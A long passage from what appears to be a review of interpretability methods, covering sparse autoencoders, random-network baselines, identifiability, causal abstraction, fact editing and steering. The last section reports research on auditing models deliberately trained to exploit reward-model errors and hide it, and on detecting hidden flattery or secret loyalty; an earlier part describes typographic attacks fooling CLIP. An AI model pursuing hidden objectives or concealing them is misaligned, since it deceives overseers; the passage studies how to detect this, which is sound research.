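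In the easier version, every feature was active equally often. An autoencoder called TopK, which uses exactly 20 features for each example, recovered 99.9% of the true features. The other three autoencoders enforce sparsity less strictly and recovered almost none. One found only 3 of the 3,200, even though its dictionary accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations.

In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. All four autoencoders explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

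These results show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the features that produced them, but not that dictionaries trained on real models are equally poor. Real features probably don't point in random directions or occur independently of one another. TopK's success in the easier version also shows how much the choice of autoencoder matters.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only a limited distance from a random start. The scores were close:

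| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The dictionary with limited movement could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but training could give it a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The comparison therefore better supports the claim that the usual measures can't distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones than the claim that trained dictionaries are no better than chance.

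Other researchers are developing stricter tests. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) matches each learned direction with a different known feature and checks how many directions are duplicates. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to test the benchmarks themselves. It compares 35 trained dictionaries with deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect one built from the known features. A valid benchmark should score the perfect dictionary above the damaged ones.

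### Readable features in a random transformer

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by randomising the network's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both fully trained versions and versions with random weights.

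Researchers fitted autoencoders to trained and random versions of Pythia models, then automatically generated descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge which words in new text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

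The scores do measure something, because they fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared. A random transformer still receives the same vector for the same word, and its layers can preserve the structure of the text. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so a dictionary could recover them.

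Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the description scores didn't reflect. In random transformers, features in every layer usually responded to one word or a few. In trained transformers, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would. Heap and colleagues show that a good description score isn't evidence of something the model learned, but they don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing useful from trained models.

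It may also be specific to language. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to a single move the way a topic often corresponds to a word.

### Sentiment in a network that never learned to read

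In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a version of the dead salmon experiment on a randomly initialised BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then looked for correlations between the reviews' sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that correlations at least this strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

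They deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests. If a researcher checks 100 unrelated directions, about five will pass at this significance level by chance, so a correction would probably remove these findings. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. That is a harder problem, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", even in a network that has learned nothing about either word.

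### Comparing a result with random networks

The paper proposes a test that makes the random network the standard of comparison:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Apply exactly the same method to each copy, including training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

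With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, because if training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first. If even one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above 0.05. With 100 copies, up to four can match the trained network and p stays below 0.05.

Twenty copies are enough for one test, but not for a separate test on each of BERT's 12 layers. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, which requires at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best score from any layer with each copy's best score requires fewer copies, because there is only one test.

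The paper applied the method to three probing results, using 100 random copies for each. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT did far better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies in any layer. Part-of-speech probes outperformed those on random copies only in the middle layers.

The third result was about the locations of places around the world. The random copies of a small Pythia model kept the trained word vectors, so the test measured only what the later layers added. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. The trained model had learned something about geography beyond its word vectors, though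 much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The test stops probing results from getting credit for information that was already in the input. Failing the test doesn't mean that the information is absent. The paper also claims that no false findings of this kind can remain if all the weights are randomised. This claim is too strong, because a test with a 5% threshold will still let through up to one random network in 20.

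A random network isn't always a good stand-in for one that computes nothing. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas, 2024) found that transformers could learn surprisingly capable algorithms even when only the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors were trained and everything in between stayed random. A method that finds structure in a random network may therefore be describing something the network really does. Comparing a trained network with a random one is still useful for finding out what training added.

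### Are planted circuits too tidy?

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests of three criteria for a circuit: that it preserves the model's behaviour, contains the parts responsible for that behaviour, and includes nothing unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that people had built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

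The discovered circuits may be incomplete, but learned mechanisms may also be less separate from the rest of the network than planted ones. GPT-2's circuit for choosing between Mary and John has both problems. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activation of each part of the model and measured how often the answer changed. Some parts outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the activation of the first block of neurons, which Wang and colleagues hadn't studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

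In the planted networks, by contrast, training ensured that swapping parts outside the circuit had almost no effect. A method that succeeds there shows it can find a circuit with a clear boundary. Each of those networks also performs only one task, whereas a language model reuses many of its parts across thousands of tasks.

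## Could several different mechanisms fit the same evidence?

Without a planted circuit to check it against, an explanation may pass every test even though other explanations would pass them too. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the available evidence rules out all the others.

Lack of identifiability is different from measurement error. In the small network with two copies of x, the output is w₁x + w₂x, so recordings reveal only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. If the recordings were noisy, averaging more of them would give a better estimate of the sum, but no number of recordings would show whether w₁ is 0, ½ or 1. In general, a set of possible explanations is identifiable if different explanations always predict different data:

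θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

Here θ and θ′ are two explanations, and P_θ is the distribution of data that θ predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's conflicting results arise because this condition fails, a problem that better statistics alone can't fix.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether several different mechanisms could fit the same evidence. They trained networks to compute Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation and check each one.

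They tried the two usual ways of looking for a mechanism. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts do. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the same network.

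A three-unit circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Hidden unit p is on if at least one switch is on, and hidden unit q is on only if both are. The output unit is on when p is on and q is off.

| Switches | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | Off | Off |
| One on | On | Off | On |
| Both on | On | On | Off |

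The rule "p and not q" gives the right output in every row, but so does "p and q differ". The rules disagree only when p is off and q is on, which no setting of the switches produces. There are also four ways to decide which state of each hidden unit counts as "true", so eight descriptions fit the table.

The choice of labels is harmless, like the choice between miles and kilometres, but the choice of rule matters, and one experiment settles it. A researcher runs the network with both switches off and copies in q's activation from a run with both on. The output should stay off if the rule is "p and not q" and turn on if the rule is "p and q differ". It stays off, which leaves four descriptions that differ only in their labels.

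Méloux and colleagues could not always narrow their networks down to a single explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only the faithful and minimal ones, and random networks also had multiple explanations. Nobody could repeat the full count on a language model. A larger network has far more candidate explanations, but its more varied inputs could rule some of them out.

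An explanation can name the wrong cause and still pass a causal test if the range of inputs is too narrow. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. Only the first affects the output. An algorithm that computes the output from the second input still counts as a valid causal abstraction, because interventions on the intermediate step have the effects the algorithm predicts. Giving the model the inputs 1 and 0 exposes the mistake, since the model outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0.

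One commenter suggested limiting the explanation to cases where the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but not the explanation good. That seems right, because the explanation would still name the wrong input. The author sees the puzzle as a sign of a fundamental limit to causal abstraction, but the example supports a weaker conclusion because it allows interventions only on the intermediate step, and a researcher could also change one input by itself.

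### When the map does the work

Most researchers who test for causal abstraction use simple maps between the network and the algorithm, such as a rotation followed by a choice of coordinates, but the definition doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, swapping activations can rule out almost no algorithms.

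Suppose a network has to say whether a and b, each 0 or 1, are the same or different. Its hidden layer holds the number h = 1 + 2a + b, and it answers "different" if h is between 1.5 and 3.5. A researcher proposes that it stores a as a separate variable, v, and then compares v with b. To test this, the researcher must be able to change v while leaving b alone. No input produces an activation that means "a and b are both 0, but v is 1", so the map is free to choose one. It can choose whichever activation gives the answer the algorithm predicts:

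| a, b | Normal h | Normal answer | h chosen for the other value of v | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | Same | 2.1 | Different |
| 0, 1 | 2 | Different | 4.1 | Same |
| 1, 0 | 3 | Different | 1.1 | Same |
| 1, 1 | 4 | Same | 3.1 | Different |

Every change to v now has the predicted effect, so the proposed algorithm gets a perfect score. But the researcher could have made a similar table for an algorithm that stores b, or one that stores whether both numbers are 1. The table contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn each h into an answer.

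Sutter and colleagues' theorem generalises this trick. It makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the map can always tell which input the network received.
3. Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output, so the map can always find one that gives the required answer.
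4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that performs the task, there is a map that aligns the network with it perfectly. The second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The paper's summary says that "any neural network" can be mapped to any algorithm. This is slightly broader than the theorem, because the fifth assumption excludes networks that give wrong answers.

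The experiments also included such networks, which the theorem does not cover. Sutter and colleagues first returned to judging whether (w = x) = (y = z), and compared rotations with a flexible, reversible neural network as the map. With rotations, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two equalities were no longer stored separately there. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The flexible map also reached over 80% on a network with random weights. However, accuracy stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

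They also tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet the flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied that ability.

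When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The false explanation failed this test on different names, although it had passed a test on new sentences with the same names.

### Does a wall run a word processor?

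Philosophers have had a version of this argument for decades. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object implements every computation of a certain simple kind. For example, a computation might pass through the states A, B, A, B. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so it passes through four physical states, s₁ to s₄. If we map s₁ and s₃ to A and s₂ and s₄ to B, the rock has gone through the same steps as the computation. In 1992, John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him contained some pattern of moving molecules with the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

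Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such arguments convinced many philosophers to set stricter criteria. David Chalmers proposed an influential one in 1996. On his account, the states of a computation are made up of several components. A physical system implements the computation only if it has corresponding parts that affect one another in the corresponding ways, including how they would have done so if they had been in other states. The rock fails because the map covers only the four states it passed through, not what it would have done from a different starting point.

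Chalmers's reply defeats Putnam's map but not the one in the table above. That map can be used to predict what the network would answer if v were different, and the network gives the predicted answers. The map looks suspicious because v isn't a natural part of the network, so ruling the map out requires restricting what can count as a part.

Geiger and colleagues define a system as implementing an algorithm if someone can recode the system's variables, using a recoding from an approved class, and then group them so that they match the algorithm under interventions. This definition makes the choice of class explicit, but they don't specify which class to approve.

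It can be unclear whether a circuit implements a particular algorithm. For example, an algorithm checks whether the first two of four objects are the same, checks whether the last two are, and compares the results. A circuit stores the result for the first pair and the final answer, but not the result for the second pair. An experimenter can recover that result by comparing the two stored values. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the second pair must differ. With that recoding, the circuit implements the algorithm. But overwriting the stored result for the first pair also changes the recovered result for the second, so changing only the first would require rewiring how the circuit calculates its final answer. If only direct changes to stored values count, the circuit doesn't implement the algorithm.

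### Questions, forms and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state such choices for any method. The researcher specifies:

- which questions the explanation has to answer, such as what the network outputs normally or what it would output with one part changed, and how much weight each question gets;
- which forms of explanation are allowed, such as circuits or linear probes;
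- how to measure the error between the network's answer and the explanation's answer.

An explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The problem is identifiable if only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest possible error, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as labels. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case in which the questions are swaps of activations, the allowed explanations are the possible alignments, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, so the accuracy is 1 − L(e).

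The paper works through a network in which units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits. Each predicts what the network would do if every unit outside the circuit were fixed at 0:

| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
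| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Actual network* | *0* | *1* | *1* | *1* |

Normal runs rule out only the empty circuit. Setting A to 1 rules out "B only", and setting B to 1 rules out "A only", so only the circuit with both units remains.

An explanation that correctly answers every question on a long list also correctly answers every question on a shorter list taken from it. Richer interventions can therefore rule out explanations that had been perfect, but they can never bring back a rejected one. Narrowing the questions can't rule any out, so a researcher who can't decide between two circuits won't solve the problem by restricting the claim to normal runs. This holds only when at least one of the allowed explanations is perfect. If all of them are approximate, new questions can change which one has the lowest error.

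When many models fit the same recordings, the paper recommends allowing fewer forms of model as well as using richer interventions. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows why causal methods also need the restriction on forms. It covers every swap between real inputs, so if any map is allowed, more such swaps can't rule out the wrong algorithms.

### Restricting the maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store the relevant variables along directions or in flat subspaces, so that later layers can read them with a weighted sum.

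There is some evidence for this assumption. In the network that judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), Geiger and colleagues note that treating groups of neurons as variables didn't work, but a rotation was enough. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter's team tested, the flexible eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned to choose the right name. A method whose score rises when the model learns the task is better evidence about the model than one that scores the same on random weights. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they can't justify it formally.

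However, linear maps can miss real variables. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction indicated which symbol it was and whose size indicated its place in the sequence. A linear map can't separate the two cleanly. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly like this in a large pretrained language model.

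Linear maps can also find false variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one of the paper's tests, they could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The adder's apparent variable for a + b was a simpler example of a false variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented.

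Restricting maps to linear ones therefore helps but is not enough. Researchers can reduce the risk by running the same search on random networks and by testing on names or facts not used in the search.

Another proposal restricts the algorithms instead. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends taking candidate algorithms from linguistic theory, such as its rules for how sounds change or how words depend on one another. Researchers would then not have to test arbitrary algorithms, but the tests would be no more reliable, because an unrestricted map could fit a wrong linguistic rule as easily as a right one.

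### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, and a preference for small circuits applies the same idea to networks. In the case of A and B, the smallest circuits that fit the normal runs are "A only" and "B only". Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats them alike gives no reason to prefer one circuit over the other. The later interventions also show that both are wrong and that the larger circuit is right. Simplicity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between explanations only after they have passed the same demanding tests. Preferring simple explanations also assumes that training tends to produce simple mechanisms, and the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that it doesn't always.

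Even when there is a single smallest circuit, finding it may be impractical. A circuit could include or leave out each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits. A method might not need to check them all, but Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. Roughly, this means that no known method can solve every case without the time required becoming impractically long as networks get larger.

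This is a separate problem from identifiability. A network might have exactly one smallest circuit that nobody can find, or several that are easy to find. The result concerns the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. But it means that a search method that quickly returns a small circuit usually can't guarantee there isn't a smaller one. A researcher who chooses between circuits by simplicity may therefore be comparing only the ones the search happened to find.

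### Keeping more than one explanation

If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, a researcher can report all of them. After normal runs of the network with units A and B, it is accurate to report that either unit may be enough, but not that the circuit is A. For a language model, the full list of explanations could be far too long to write down.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying the interpretation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

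To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit, which should leave the mechanism alone. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should be as close to the other's activations as to those of its own variants. In each of n rounds, the method makes one comparison for each network and adds 1 to a total s whenever a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. The score is

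1 − |s/n − 1|

If the interpretations are the same, each network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n is about 1 and the score is near 1. If they differ, each network is nearly always closer to its own variant, so s/n is near 2 and the score is near 0.

They tested the method on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. They used 100 networks for each algorithm, and networks that shared an algorithm scored high with each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with those that look for duplicates, so the score also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

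Sun and Toneva then compared language models on choosing between Mary and John. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times larger, at least for this task.

The method doesn't entirely avoid the identifiability problem. Making the variants requires knowing which parts of the network are outside the circuit, and for the language models this came from earlier circuit studies. If those studies missed a backup pathway, the variants might not share the original's mechanism. The method also depends on limiting the allowed maps. Sun and Toneva explain that without a limit, every circuit would implement the same trivial interpretation, so asking whether two networks share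 an interpretation would tell us nothing.

Some researchers deny that an explanation has to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic view and holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. Realists instead think that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. The paper points out that realists need identifiability most, because without it the evidence can't show which algorithm the network implements.

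The pragmatic view works when the remaining explanations agree about everything the user wants to know. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the network with A and B can use "A only", "B only" or both. But someone who wants to switch the output off needs the explanation that includes both, because removing either one leaves the other to produce the same output.

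## Do the explanations predict and control behaviour on new inputs?

An explanation of a mechanism should hold on new inputs. If a part causes a behaviour, changing the part should change the behaviour on those inputs too, as long as the rest of the mechanism works the same way there. A correlation may fail when the data change. In the small network with two copies of x, the idle copy predicts the output perfectly until somebody changes one copy without the other.

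Predicting a behaviour and controlling it are separate tests, and a method can pass one while failing the other.

### Writing that fools a vision model

OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision system it announced in 2021, on images together with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in pictures and in writing (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

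If later layers treat writing and pictures alike, writing should be able to substitute for an object. OpenAI reports that activating the finance neuron with writing made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". In another example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

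This was a successful prediction about unusual inputs, but it didn't depend entirely on the neurons. According to the contribution notes in Goh and colleagues' paper, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the discovery that it used text to classify images. Somebody could have learned that much by testing CLIP without looking inside it. The neurons add more in the dollar-sign case because they connect a particular string to a particular wrong answer.

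The neurons also don't explain some of CLIP's abilities. CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, but OpenAI's researchers found no neuron for the city and no simple combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city".

### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers have tried to find where language models store facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps engineers choose where to edit the model to change that fact.

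Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure what share of the lost probability returns.

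To change facts, they used several methods, including ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. ROME alters one weight matrix, W, in a block of neurons. Suppose W receives the input k when the model reads about the Space Needle, and the output v would make the model name a different city. The simplest suitable edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This gives W′k = v and leaves the output unchanged for any input perpendicular to k. ROME refines the formula with statistics about other subjects to limit side effects. Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit because tracing had, on average, pointed to that part of the model.

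Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts instead of averages, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got right. For each fact, they tried to make the model give a false answer by editing different layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 99%.

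Tracing results barely helped predict where edits would succeed. If tracing showed where to edit, its results would correlate positively with edit success. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect ROME's average score, which was above 96% in every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held across four editing methods and five goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result did not depend on the use of noise, since a method that located facts by setting activations to zero led to the same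 conclusion.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact, although many papers have used edits to confirm such claims. They think tracing shows where the information is during a normal run, which is a different question, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong.

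### Detecting a concept and producing it

A similar gap appears when researchers try to make a model talk about a chosen subject. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 models and for steering the models to produce them, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary requests.

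A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection (best is 1) | Steering (best is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
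| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors, but adding its direction to the activations steered the model worse than a dictionary feature did. Using labelled examples to choose dictionary features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

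One possible reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make this point about the encoders of sparse autoencoders. Suppose one unit holds a concept plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. Subtracting the second unit from the first detects the concept perfectly. But the concept changes only the first unit, while pushing the activations along the detector's direction changes both.

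Jørgensen and Hansen also think that AxBench underrated dictionary features. Its features came with automatically generated descriptions, which Wu and colleagues had themselves suspected were shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

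The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because LoRA was scored on a different set of concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler. But the features nearly caught up with prompting on how well the output included the concept, so easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement. The result suggests that some of the failure in AxBench came from wrong descriptions of features, not from the features themselves. It also shows that a feature that tracks a concept often helps produce it, since removing the step that selected features by their effect on the output made only a modest difference.

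### A living room in French

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionaries on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected features that represent concepts to help most when examples were scarce or misleading.

For each task, one study trained five kinds of ordinary probe and others that used only a small number of dictionary features. It picked the probe that did best in validation and tested it on new examples. Choosing from both types led to a dictionary probe being picked for 14 tasks, and gave slightly worse results overall than choosing from ordinary probes alone. Dictionary probes also gave no average advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other or when some training labels were wrong.

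Eight of the tasks used altered test inputs, such as translations or misspelt names, and dictionary probes again often did worse than ordinary ones. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had a 0.99 chance of ranking an English sentence that mentioned a living room above one that didn't. On French translations, this fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for the original data but implied a more general concept than the feature had captured. The model may well represent living rooms in both languages, so the failure is better evidence of a limitation in the dictionary than in the model.

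An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for dictionary features. It combined each feature's activations across all the words in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. When they also combined activations across all the words, dictionary features beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave ordinary probes a good way to combine words too, so much of the apparent advantage came from comparing dictionary features with weaker probes.

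A dictionary feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences did help the team notice, unexpectedly, that a standard dataset had labelled many of them grammatical. An ordinary probe exposed similar errors once the team looked for them, but the feature was considerably better at classifying the mislabelled sentences.

Neel Nanda, the senior researcher on that study, leads the same kind of work at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from his team, says that they had expected dictionary probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but that the probes mostly did not. The team also got poor results when it used dictionaries to make a model unlearn information, and has since reduced its work on dictionaries. It still considers them powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but prefers simpler methods when the researcher already knows what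 to study.

There is less evidence on whether circuits explain behaviour on prompts other than those used to find them. The account of how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John was only partly correct when the prompt included an extra sentence about Mary. Joshi and colleagues list such brittleness among the field's recurring problems, noting that removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts but the circuit proves unreliable when the inputs change.

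### Looking for a planted objective

Audits test whether these methods can reveal something that matters to a model's developer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a secret objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which imitate human judgements and score a language model's answers during training. The team first trained the language model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide what it was doing.

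The model also exploited the other five, and new errors described in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of specific behaviours.

Four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. The three with access to the model and its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The fastest team looked for dictionary features related to suspicious behaviour and found training documents that strongly activated them. Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search, which compares texts by the similarity of their numerical representations, could have found the documents too. They also found other uses of dictionaries that worked better than this search.

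All three successful teams found the documents that described the errors. An objective that a model learned gradually, from data that never stated it, might be much harder to find. Four teams are also too few to show which method is best.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

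The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised success to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Dictionaries helped little on any type of model, and steering models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

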